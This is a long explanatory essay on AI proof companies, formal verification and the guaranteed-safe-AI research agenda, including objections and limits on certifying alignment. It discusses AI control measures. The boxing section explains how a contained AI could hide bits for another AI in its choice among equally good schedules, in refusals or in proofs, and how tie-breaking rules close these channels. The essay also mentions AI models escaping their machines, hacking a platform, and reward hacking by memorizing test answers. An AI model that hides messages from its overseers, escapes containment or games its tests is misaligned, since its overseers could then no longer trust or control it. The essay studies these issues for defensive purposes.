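Harmonic compares Aristotle only with the language models that the original VERINA paper tested, and Axiom compares itself with the two older provers. Neither comparison is demanding now. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since o4-mini, and Anthropic has used Claude to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. A model that can do that would presumably do well on short programs. The scores therefore show that machines can now prove small programs correct, but not that a customer needs a specialist company to do it.

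A system that could prove everything but wrote code and specifications only as well as o4-mini did would get both right 31% of the time (0.614 × 0.510), assuming its successes on the two were independent. Current models surely do better at both, but no improvement in proving alone would raise that 31%. Neither company reported a score for writing specifications in its announcement.

### Circuits too large for the usual checkers

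Chip designers are likely early customers because they already pay for verification. A finished chip can't be patched the way a website can. Hong told Madrona that checking a design takes three to four times as much time and three to four times as many people as making it.

Much of this work uses solvers that automatically search for a combination of values that breaks a rule. The number of combinations can grow too fast for the solvers to handle. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a design contains many such parts. Engineers therefore often shrink the counter, say to 4 bits and 16 values, so that the solver can finish. They can then miss a fault that appears only when the counter gets large.

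A proof in Lean can use induction instead. If the rule holds when the chip starts, and each tick of the clock preserves it, it holds forever, whatever the size of the counter. Hong said that Axiom's prover had verified a piece of a circuit that was too large for a standard checker. The proof needed only hundreds of lines of Lean, whereas most of the company's Putnam proofs ran to thousands. She added that it was a small local part of a circuit, not an entire chip. Outsiders can't yet judge the claim because she named neither the circuit nor the competing tool.

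Harmonic's move to Verilog takes it into the same market. Its support for C may matter more for security, because much old and exposed software is written in C, including the core of PHP. C support is also harder to get right, because a proof about a C program depends on someone's formal account of how C behaves, including when memory runs out.

### A helicopter and a fusion reactor

The best evidence that verified software can resist real attackers predates all of these companies. It comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme under Kathleen Fisher that built formally verified software for vehicles. In its best-known trial, in 2015, professional attackers started with control of one part of the computer system on Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. They had six weeks to get from there into the flight controls and failed.

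Much of the helicopter's software had no proof. The proofs mattered most in seL4, a small operating-system kernel that kept the parts separate, so that an attacker who took over one part couldn't reach the next. Verifying this separation was enough for this purpose, and took far less work than verifying the software in every part. The engineers could also state the requirement fairly briefly, because "these two parts can't affect each other" is simpler to specify than "this helicopter flies well".

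David Dalrymple cited HACMS in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, the British research agency that funded his programme. He said HACMS had proved that "formally verified software can be made meaningfully secure", and that AI might now make the process faster and cheaper. He wanted to start with a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

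The main change is in how much work verification takes. The original proof for seL4 covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, which explains why so few organisations tried. If AI provers cut the work a hundredfold, much more infrastructure would become worth verifying. The results in mathematics make such a reduction look plausible, but one helicopter's resistance to an attack is little evidence that software verified by AI would do as well.

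Harmonic's own example from practice is much weaker. Soni reports that DIII-D, a fusion laboratory in the United States, said Aristotle rebuilt some of its reactor-control software in only four hours. The system worked from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. This is impressive programming, but it is hard to use as evidence about safety because Soni doesn't say what Aristotle proved about the new software or whether that software has ever controlled the reactor.

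The possible proofs vary greatly in value. A proof that the program never divides by zero would be useful but modest. A proof that it issues a command within a millisecond would also need a model of the computer. A proof that it keeps the hot gas away from the reactor's walls would need a model of the gas and be only as good as that model. A 254-word prompt can't contain all this, so any fuller specification must have come from the paper, from DIII-D's existing software, or from Aristotle. If it came from Aristotle, someone at the laboratory needs to read it before the software runs.

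### Provers in the hands of attackers

Attackers can use provers too. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long argued for provably safe technology, wrote in a 2024 note about Harmonic's funding that he expected strong provers to help attackers narrow their search for weaknesses. Defenders would also gain, because they can reuse components already proved correct.

Pruning reduces the number of routes through a program that an attacker has to consider when looking for a flaw. A program with 20 yes-or-no branches can have up to 2^20 routes, about a million. If a prover shows that ten of the branches have no bearing on the flaw, the attacker has only 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of the others left to try. The proof narrows the search without showing that a flaw exists.

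A failed proof can expose a flaw in a program. When Aristotle tried to prove that the frequency program met its specification, it returned a list on which the program fails. If the specification had been "this program never leaks a password", the same search would have returned an input that leaks one. A defender can use that input to fix the program, but an attacker who finds it first can use it to break in. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI drew the same lesson from PHP, where models that help researchers find flaws could also speed up the writing of malicious tools.

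Reuse favours the defender because a proof stays valid as attackers' models improve. If a verified image decoder is used in 10,000 products, one proof rules out the same kinds of flaw in all of them. Without the proof, everyone has to search for flaws and patch them again each time the attackers' models get better. This is the best reason to think that provers will favour defence in the long run.

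This advantage depends on each product satisfying the component's conditions, as `ShowChecked` had to satisfy those of `OpenReport`. If the conditions are too weak, all 10,000 products inherit the same gap, which would make finding it worth an attacker's effort.

Existing software is a more immediate problem. At the time of the PHP disclosure, 73% of installations were running versions that no longer received support, according to Tom's Hardware. Operators who haven't installed free fixes for years won't install a verified replacement soon. So for some time attackers will have better tools while most of their targets stay as they are. Of Omohundro's two effects, the attackers' gains may well come first.

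AI that looks for bugs also competes with AI that proves their absence. In OpenAI's programme *Patch the Planet*, which Calif belongs to, security engineers review AI findings before they reach a project's maintainers. A bug search can start on an old program without anyone writing a specification. Daniel hopes that developers will use such tools on software before they release it. For many products, searching for bugs will be cheaper than proving their absence. It offers less certainty, because a search can miss bugs, whereas a proof rules out the stated fault altogether.

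### What programmers can't write down

Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, objected to all this in the New York Times report. "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct", he said. He accepted that AI can verify code in some places, but not that "all problems in the code will suddenly go away". The report's example was a social media service, which has to handle whatever millions of users do.

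He is right, but his objection weakens the companies' slogans more than their plans. Nobody can formally define a good social media feed, but an engineer can still require that no user reads another's private messages without permission, and that an uploaded photo never runs as a program. The first requirement takes some work because someone has to define "permission", and a company may later change the definition. The second is nearly the same for every service. Verification could remove faults of the second kind and some of the first, but people would still disagree about what makes a good feed.

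This makes Tenev's forecast ambiguous. If most software is eventually "formally verified" in the sense that it never corrupts memory, the world will be much safer from attacks like the one on PHP. But a buyer may take "formally verified" to mean that the software does what it should.

### Thieves, careless models and hostile ones

Most of this case for verification concerns ordinary security. The PHP engine's faults came from decisions people made long before language models could write code, and the likely attackers are criminals and governments. A proof that rules out such faults is worth having even if no AI system ever has bad aims.

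Some of the protection carries over to misaligned AI. Theorem's phrase "untrusted generators" covers both a model that makes mistakes and one that plants a flaw on purpose, and the check applies equally to both. If the condition on `OpenReport` is right, no accepted program can bypass it, even one written by a hostile model. The model can still cause harm in ways the specification doesn't cover.

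Verified software could also hold back AI systems that attack from outside or try to leave the machine they run on. Tom's Hardware mentions one such case, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. The kind of separation seL4 gave the helicopter would block escapes that rely on a software flaw, but it would not stop an agent that uses a password someone gave it or talks an employee into opening a connection.

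A model rewarded for passing tests during training can learn to cheat by memorizing the expected answers. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat in this way, because the model "must prove correctness for all cases". Training coding models on proofs might therefore produce fewer models that habitually fake results. The models would still learn to satisfy whatever specification they received, including one that an attacker wrote.

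## Theorem provers in the guaranteed safe AI programme, and the objections to it

Software verification is meant only to rule out particular faults, so it doesn't need a specification that excludes all harm. Some safety researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, is a family of research agendas for getting quantitative or proved safety guarantees from a world model, a specification and a verifier. It is the research position closest to that of the companies, and some people have been involved in both. Christian Szegedy, later of Morph Labs and Math Inc, is a core author of the 2024 paper that defined the approach.

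A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the boldest version of the case in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. However clever a system gets, it can't prove a false theorem, and a small program can check any proof it offers. People could therefore require an AI to prove that each action is safe, and the check would work whether or not the AI was aligned.

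Tegmark and Omohundro would also build proof checks into machines. Chips would run only programs that carry a safety proof, and DNA synthesizers and drones would need a proof before they operate. If a terrorist tried to use AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it, any one of these checks could stop the attack. But nearly every chip and synthesizer in the world would need a check, and proving that a DNA sequence is safe requires a formal account of what it does in a human body.

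They divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they called the last two steps the "really hard" ones. Provers have since improved most on those two steps, so writing the specification now looks harder by comparison.

### A reservoir in Lean

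Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) begin *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with the weakness of testing. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. The paper seeks similar guarantees for AI from three components.

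The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a reliable bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is accurate.

A few lines of Lean can express a toy version in which an AI has written a controller for a reservoir that overflows above 100 units.

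```lean
-- world model: the level one hour later
def levelAfter (level inflow outflow : Nat) : Nat :=
  level + inflow - outflow

-- the AI's controller: open the gates above 90
def release (level : Nat) : Nat :=
  if level > 90 then 5 else 0

theorem no_overflow (level inflow : Nat)
    (start : level ≤ 100) (rain : inflow ≤ 5) :
    levelAfter level inflow (release level) ≤ 100 := by
  unfold levelAfter release; split <;> omega      -- accepted
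```

The world model consists of `levelAfter` and the assumption `rain`, that no more than 5 units flow in per hour. The specification is the `≤ 100` at the end of the theorem. The last line is the proof, which Lean checks. If the water level is at or below 100 at the start of an hour, it is also at or below 100 at the end. The same then holds for every later hour, so the reservoir never overflows.

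The sorting example needed no world model, because whether a list is in order doesn't depend on anything outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. In the reservoir example, people care about the outcome, which depends on the rain as well as the system's outputs.

The paper ranks ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give if it worked. World models go up to level 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is level 1, and a set of causal models that experts have fully audited is level 3. Specifications run from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything that people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are level 3. Verifiers go up to level 10, and a strong guarantee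 needs at least level 8. A machine-checked proof is level 9, and a proof doesn't need to go higher because people only have to understand the checker.

### Which parts the companies supply

In the reservoir example, a company like Harmonic or Axiom would mainly supply the last line.

| Part | In the reservoir example | What the companies supply |
|---|---|---|
| World model | `levelAfter` and the limit on inflow | For software and chips, formal accounts of how the language or circuit behaves; little for the physical world |
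| Specification | The level stays at or below 100 | Drafts made by autoformalization, which a person has to check |
| Verifier | Lean and the search for a proof | Proof search, their main product; others maintain Lean's kernel |

The companies are thus strong in one of the three parts and offer some help with another. How useful this is depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is replacing old, buggy software with verified software that does the same job. Autoformalization would infer the intended behaviour from the old code, and several of the companies want to sell something close to this. Another is a household robot that must not hurt anyone. It needs a model of homes and the people in them, and none of the companies has shown one.

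The paper also describes how to train a prover, following a 2020 proposal by Szegedy. One model translates mathematics into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and the two improve together. A formal statement counts as a correct translation if the prover can prove it and it helps to prove other statements, as its informal original does. The second condition is a sensible guard against translations that are true but trivial, but it is weaker against a slightly wrong definition, since many theorems may still follow from it.

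Dalrymple and colleagues expected such a prover to be fairly safe to build. It would be given only mathematics and computer science, act only by adding facts to a formal library, and have little information about the world it might try to gain power over. The provers of 2026 have a broader scope. Aristotle accepts questions about medicine and finance, and Claude, which formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model. These provers have the skill at proof that Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for, but people can no longer rely on their ignorance of the world for safety.

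### Eight equally good schedules

Dalrymple (2023) conceded in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that formally verifying a fully general AI "may be impossible". He proposed using such an AI to write problem specifications and then solutions that people could certify. The proposal became Safeguarded AI, his £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA.

On The Cognitive Revolution, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers use inside a containment vessel. The AI works on a sealed computer and receives a problem stated in the language of the world model. It produces an artifact, such as a program, an engineering plan or a small neural network that does one job, along with a proof that the artifact meets the criteria. If a checker accepts the proof, the artifact leaves the container while the AI stays inside.

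Dalrymple calls this boxing, the same term Quinn Dougherty used for Morph Labs' plan. Unlike Morph Labs, Dalrymple has an answer to the problem that a specification usually leaves the AI some choice in how to satisfy it.

Suppose a hospital asks for a nursing schedule that covers every shift at the lowest cost, and eight schedules are equally good. The AI can pick any of them. Since 8 = 2³, its pick can carry three bits of information, for instance to another AI that sees the schedule and knows the code. If this happens every day for a year, the picks carry 1,095 bits, enough for a message of about 137 characters, even though every schedule would have a valid proof.

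Dalrymple's remedy is to add tie-breaking rules until one answer is left. The hospital could prefer the schedule with the fewest night shifts in a row, then the one with the fewest changes from last week, then the one that comes first in alphabetical order. With one schedule left, the choice carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The AI also has to prove that the answer is unique, and the condition is easy to state in Lean:

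```lean
def OnlyBest {α : Type} (best : α → Prop) (a : α) : Prop :=
  best a ∧ ∀ b, best b → b = a

theorem no_choice {α : Type} {best : α → Prop} {a b : α}
    (ha : OnlyBest best a) (hb : OnlyBest best b) : a = b :=
  hb.2 a ha.1      -- accepted
```

The definition requires that `a` is a best answer and that any other best answer equals it. The theorem is that any two answers that pass this test must be the same, so a friendly AI and a hostile one would have to return the same schedule.

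His own example in the interview is the design of a protective mask. An AI could engrave a hidden message in the shape, so the specification requires the smoothest possible surface, then the most uniform curvature, and so on, for about 50 ranked criteria that nobody cares about for their own sake. If each criterion halved the number of remaining designs, 50 of them would reduce 2^50 designs, over a quadrillion, to one. Real criteria would divide the designs less evenly, but the alphabetical trick will select one of those left, as long as each can be written as a finite text.

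The AI can still send up to one bit per request by choosing whether to refuse. The proof can carry far more, because even a unique answer can have many different proofs, so the hospital would have to check the proof inside the container and delete it there. The tie-breaking rules also have to come from a source other than the AI. If the AI proposes them, and eight possible rules would each select a different schedule, it can again send three bits through its choice of rule.

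A unique answer can still be a bad one. If the hospital forgot to require an experienced nurse on every shift, the single best schedule may staff a ward with only inexperienced nurses at night. Uniqueness helps against a hostile AI because it can't choose a schedule that exploits the omission, but it doesn't add the missing requirement.

Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write specifications with unique solutions. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, so it is an informed guess. If it's roughly right, the design would be worth a great deal of money but would leave about nine tenths of the economy to other methods, and commercial developers would be under pressure to work on that part too.

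He calls building the container "the easy part" and thinks it could hold a superintelligence for 20 or 30 years, but no such container exists yet. He says today's technology can't reach the highest level on the security scale of RAND, an American research institute, though he expects that to change within a few years.

### Getting a network to write down what it knows

Max Tegmark proposes letting powerful neural networks write verified programs and then deploying only the programs. In his 2025 talk, he asked the audience to imagine that Yoshua Bengio had invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask Bengio to write the method down as a program, and then verify the program, rather than put him in the rocket to steer it.

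To show that this is becoming practical, he cited the vericoding results given at the start. When models wrote programs together with their proofs, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. He also cited the rise from 68% to 96% in the success rate for proofs of existing Dafny programs.

Comparing single models is fairer and gives a somewhat smaller rise, from 68% to 89.2%. The 89.2% is the score of Anthropic's Opus, the best single model in the results of Bursuc and colleagues. Their 96.8% is the share of problems that at least one of several models solved.

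In another test in the same paper, which used about 157 tasks from the VERINA benchmark, adding an English description to the formal specification didn't help the models. Together they solved 87.3% of the Dafny tasks with the specification alone and 86.6% with the description added. In Verus, the rate fell from 46.8% to 37.8%. Models that work mainly from the formal text won't use the English to repair a mistake in it, even if the English states the intended meaning.

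All these figures are now out of date. Harmonic later scored 96.8% on VERINA when given both the program and its specification, which suggests that proof in Lean is no longer the obstacle for short programs. Researchers have begun to use harder tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, where a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. This is closer to what engineers do, since they rarely start from an empty file.

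These benchmarks show that models can write programs on request, but they don't test the more ambitious half of Tegmark's idea, his conjecture that a network can turn a growing share of what it has learned into code, including skills that nobody has managed to program by hand. Testing that would mean taking a network that does something well, such as forecasting the weather, and seeing whether it can write an ordinary program that does the task equally well. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that interpretability would help convert networks into code automatically.

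Even then it may be unclear what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing chess well. A prover could show that a chess program only makes legal moves, because the rules are short and exact. Playing well has no similar definition, except winning or drawing from every position where that is possible. People would still have to measure the program's skill by letting it play, as they do with a neural network, but they would have a guarantee that it follows the rules.

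### Storms, gauges and the valley below

Andrew Dickson argued against the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. He objected that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough for a proof, that nobody can collect good enough data about its present state, and that harm is very hard to define formally.

The reservoir example shows all of these problems. If a storm brings in 12 units while the level is at 96, the controller releases 5 and the level rises to 103. The theorem remains true because it covers only inflows of at most 5 units. If the gauge reads 8 units too low, it shows 90 when the true level is 98, so the controller keeps the gates shut and an ordinary inflow of 5 again raises the level to 103. A controller that empties the reservoir every hour also satisfies the specification, but it floods the valley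 below.

A good engineer would fix each of these problems. She could add the gauge's error to the model, and the proof would then fail until the controller opened the gates at a lower reading. She could also limit the outflow. But Dickson argues that the dangers people fear most from advanced AI, such as new diseases or large-scale manipulation, involve bodies and societies, where the list of fixes has no clear end.

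Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to several versions of this objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε for the reservoir is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least about 92% for a year and about 42% for ten years. This is an honest way to state a guarantee, but someone has to find out what ε is, and the model has to be very accurate if people want to rely on it for long.

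They suggest two ways to handle imperfect models. Operators can verify a system for a limited period and then renew or withdraw their approval, which keeps n small. They can also watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simple backup when they see one. A meter that shows an inflow of 6 would reveal that the theorem no longer applies, perhaps hours before the water reached the top.

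They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could find one harmful plan that works without having a model good enough to rule out every harmful plan. Its knowledge might also be buried in a network that no person can audit, whereas the paper calls for models that experts can read.

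Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, and it's a good reason to write world models. Whether the effort beats ordinary testing depends on how many of the important assumptions people can write down. They might write down most of them for a power grid, but they would get very few for a chatbot that talks to lonely people.

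The paper concedes much of the objection about missing data. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation. The paper also accepts that "harm" is vague and that a convenient substitute can fail once a strong optimizer targets it. Its best answer is that people can often state what safety means for a whole system even when they can't specify each part. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to state.

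Nathan Labenz raised similar doubts with Dalrymple on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, saying that using a world model felt like "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another". Dalrymple answered that people expect the wrong thing of a world model. He said it has to support proofs that, for example, the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but doesn't have to predict the weather 15 years ahead.

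He also argued that good scientific theories are short, even though good engineering designs are incomprehensibly complicated. An AI could therefore produce a huge design with a huge proof, as long as the proof rests on scientific assumptions that people can read. He thinks science already has the right theories for things on the scale of human infrastructure. Still, he expects many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would have to audit the formal version of those theories with help from AI.

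This is convincing for power grids and supply chains, where Dalrymple is most optimistic. It's less so for biology, where far more facts are relevant. He would avoid this problem for engineered diseases by verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks, rather than trying to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. That is much easier to specify, and good masks would help against diseases that nobody foresaw. But the specification doesn't include the harm that people want to prevent, so someone has to judge informally that enough masks would prevent it.

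### What no certificate can do

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) asks whether anyone could certify that a given AI system is aligned, even with a precise mathematical definition of alignment. Agarwal requires a certification procedure to be sound, meaning it never approves a misaligned system; general, meaning it approves every aligned system and covers every possible input; and tractable, meaning it finishes in polynomial time. Polynomial time may grow with, for example, the square or cube of the system's size, but it may not double with every added part. Agarwal's theorem is that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

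A sound and general check can take far too long. In a common type of neural network, each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Earlier researchers proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. For systems that can carry out any computation, Henry Rice's 1953 theorem shows that no general method exists, even a slow one.

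A check that is both sound and fast can't cover everything. It can cover a limited range of inputs, but two systems may behave the same on those inputs and differently on others. A check that is both general and fast can score every system, much as developers rate chatbots by human feedback, but a misaligned system may score well.

The theorem assumes that the certificate must cover an unlimited range of inputs and that no finite set of inputs can settle whether a system is aligned. Agarwal calls both assumptions modelling choices. They are reasonable for a chatbot that anyone can ask anything, but neither has to hold for a controller that receives one number between 0 and 100.

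The first version, from March 2026, included a third barrier, that systems with identical outputs can have different internal goals. This fit poorly with the rest of the paper, which defines alignment by what a system computes. A revision in May, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, keeps only the computational and statistical barriers and replaces generality with completeness, the requirement to approve every aligned system.

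The revision adds an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 neurons. The property to verify is that the network returns at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square of inputs. A fast, sound method confirmed this for regions covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive from 64% on. This result illustrates the limits of that method more than it illustrates the theorem. With two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces, which a computer can check almost instantly. The network was also only 95% accurate in training, so the property may be false in parts of the square.

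*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about alignment in general but draws a narrow conclusion from the theorem. Its hardness results count against a general procedure that could certify alignment wherever a system might end up, but they don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

It matters a great deal what the companies want to certify. A proof checker is sound and fast but incomplete, because it rejects any program that comes without a proof, including many harmless ones. Lean already treats functions that call themselves this way. By default it accepts such a function only if it can establish that the calculation always ends, so it sometimes rejects functions that would end. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, but programmers manage by writing programs for which the proof is easy.

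The theorem is therefore only a weak objection to proof-carrying code or to Dalrymple's container, where the AI has to find an artifact it can prove things about. But it counts against the hope of "superintelligence aligned by default", if that means a certificate for the model itself that holds in every situation. Dalrymple had already conceded this in 2023.

### ARIA stops looking for a team

ARIA had planned to fund a machine-learning team to build specialised AI that would use the programme's proof tools. In 2025 it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview with ARIA published that November, Dalrymple said he had told colleagues he would more likely than not choose no team, and the agency's technology chief had suggested stopping the process immediately.

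His reason was that each leading general-purpose AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme started, "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". ARIA instead decided to broaden its mathematical toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. It will open-source the tools so that AI developers can train their models on them.

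His expectation has come true in mathematics. Within about a year, a general-purpose model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The other two parts of the programme have moved more slowly. A thesis of several hundred pages on the theory of world models was due in September 2026, and Dalrymple expected useful tools at the end of 2027. When he started in 2022, he predicted that the whole agenda would take five to ten years. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this now seems too late, because the agenda would already have to be complete to serve its original purpose.

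### Dalrymple turns to wisdom

Dalrymple announced his departure from ARIA in April 2026, and Nora Ammann now leads the programme. He still thinks the container is technically feasible, but his plan also assumed that governments would make every developer with enough computing power use it or an equivalent. He gave up on that part of the plan after Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a huge project to end its dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that neither side will agree to slow down if each expects the other to race.

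Dalrymple now hopes that developers will train AI systems to be wise. He wants models to learn by judging their own attempts thoughtfully, and he distrusts training in which an automatic checker assigns the rewards. Since GPT-2 came out in 2019, he has asked each new language model his own philosophical questions, and in 2025 he began to find the answers wise. According to the episode's introduction, his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote that introduction and included a warning that listeners should discount it, because Dalrymple's view flatters models like Fable 5.

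This is a remarkable change for Dalrymple, who described himself as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". He admits that his evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it to anyone else. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro distinguished a world in which advanced AI turns out to be safe from one in which people can be highly confident that it is. Dalrymple now expects advanced AI to turn out safe, but his new approach does little to let people be highly confident of that.

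He still sees a use for proofs. He expects some AI systems to go rogue and many more to be aligned, and thinks the aligned ones could form a coalition if they could prove things to each other. For example, two AI systems run by rival companies could agree to use the same defensive software once each had checked a proof that it gives the other no hidden access. Dalrymple and colleagues had already suggested that proofs could help people who don't trust each other to cooperate, as inspections do for nuclear treaties. In the new plan, most users of the proofs would be AI systems.

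### What remains for specialist companies

ARIA was judging its own plan to fund a new team, and Dalrymple named no company. Harmonic and Axiom already had working provers and far more money than that team would have received. But Dalrymple, who shares the companies' faith in proof more than almost anyone, concluded that specialised provers weren't worth funding because general models would catch up.

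The proof checker makes this worse for the specialists. A kernel accepts a valid proof whoever found it, so a customer can switch from Aristotle to Claude and trust the proofs just as much. Specialists therefore can't rely on reputation to protect them from cheaper rivals, as firms can in auditing and most other industries that sell assurance. They can still compete on price, speed and the hardest proofs, but they would have to stay ahead of companies with much larger budgets.

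The companies mostly don't supply the parts that general models haven't yet made cheap. A hospital or a grid operator needs someone to find out what it wants, state it formally, model the equipment and keep all of this up to date. Some of the companies have begun to work in that direction. Axiom's library of algebraic geometry gives others definitions to build on, if the definitions are right, and Lanyon's compact language for scientific specifications could make those specifications easier for engineers to read. ARIA's free toolkit will compete with such products but also give them something to connect to. Kolm, the programme's new proof database, is meant to accept proofs that Lean has already checked, so the companies' current work in Lean could be used there.

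## Whether these companies speed up dangerous capabilities

The companies also sell capability, and some of them describe AI that improves its own reasoning. An interviewer for the site Thought Economics introduced Axiom as being "on a mission to build a self-improving, superintelligent reasoner". Axiom makes a similar claim on its own mission page, where it promises a loop of conjecture and proof that "Realizes Self-Improving AI". Math, Inc. expects its agents to work on chips and disease cures "while self-improving at a predictable pace".

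Harmonic's founders gave the fullest account in 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*. Tenev listed "recursively self-improving" among the things AI models do well. Achim said that a program playing a board game against itself stops improving once it finds the best strategy, whereas in mathematics "there is no upper bound". Asked what determines the speed of improvement, he said it was mostly how much computing power the company puts in. Tenev named some limits, such as the gaps in Mathlib and the need for models to invent new theories.

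"Self-improvement" can mean that a model trains on its own proofs, as in Harmonic's loop, where people still design the model and the training. It can also mean that AI does the research needed to build its successor, which worries safety researchers more. Math, Inc. comes closer to this second meaning when it lists "AI algorithm development itself" among the problems for its agents. Carina Hong of Axiom told Thought Economics that a strong mathematical system, combined with a strong coding system, might advance the theory of deep learning and support AI researchers.

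### Turning computer time into proofs

Training a model on its own attempts requires a way to grade them. Lean can do this without a person, for as many attempts as the company can afford. In Axiom's design, a conjecturer model proposes a statement, and a prover model looks for a proof or a counterexample. Any result Lean accepts joins a growing library. Both models then train on the successes and failures before the next round.

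Repeated attempts matter because a model can learn from a rare success. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. If training on such successes raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 96%, and the model starts to find occasional proofs for problems it couldn't solve before.

The loop gets nothing from a problem the model never solves. Achim told Sequoia that Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the model is getting closer to one. Tenev's answer was to break hard problems into smaller ones and measure difficulty by the number of lines of Lean in a solution. That measure is rough at best. Levent Alpöge, who released the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, joked that he "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.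 He expects much of the code to turn out to be unnecessary.

Choosing what to prove is harder still, and Hong calls it an open research problem. A conjecturer that earned a reward for every provable statement could produce these forever:

```lean
theorem shuffled (a b c : Nat) :
    a + b + c + 0 = c + b + a := by omega      -- accepted
```

Lean's kernel checks objectively whether a proof is correct, but a full self-improving loop also needs a way to judge which results are worth proving, and Lean doesn't provide one. Math, Inc. proposes to value a result by how many others depend on it. This is sensible, but a model could raise its score by splitting one proof into 50 lemmas that cite each other.

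### Better reasoning without better aims

The case against the companies assumes that their claims are true. On those claims, the loop can improve models without limit, runs on computing power instead of scarce human graders, and produces reasoning skill that carries over to programming and AI research. Hong says that pairing ordinary language with a checkable one also gives strong results with "less compute, a smaller model". If all this is right, the companies are making general reasoning cheaper for everybody, including people who will not confine it. The loop does not improve a model's aims, because it rewards any proof that Lean accepts, regardless of those aims.

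Both Harmonic and Axiom compare their plans to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game go. The original version learned from human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without them. Tenev told Sequoia that AI for mathematics would inevitably go the same way, with models producing most of their own training data.

Dalrymple started taking AI safety seriously because of AlphaGo Zero. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it was "a huge negative update", because it suggested that a system could become very good at destructive things without learning from people. He now thinks models pick up a slight leaning towards good from human writing. If so, a training loop that replaces human writing with machine-made proofs gives up some of that benefit. The loss may be small in practice, since Aristotle is built on a language model, which has already learned from human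 writing.

The companies can reasonably reply that a system that proves theorems has a narrow skill, no need to act in the world, and a reward that is much harder to cheat than software tests. Provers can also secure the software that attackers target, although Omohundro expects attackers to benefit too.

But Harmonic and Axiom can't rely too heavily on the argument that their systems' skills are narrow, because they tell investors and customers the opposite. If skill in Lean doesn't transfer to other domains, the loop is less dangerous, but the bet that mathematics leads to general reasoning also fails. The plan to sell verified software could still work, since it needs only a modest step from theorems about numbers to theorems about programs.

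### From algebra to contract law

Most of the founders' evidence for transfer is about people. Tenev told Sequoia that after years of hard mathematics he found code and contracts easy to pick up. Hong said that many top law students come from science and engineering. These stories are weak evidence even about people, since those who do well in mathematics may have been good at other things all along. They are even weaker evidence about neural networks.

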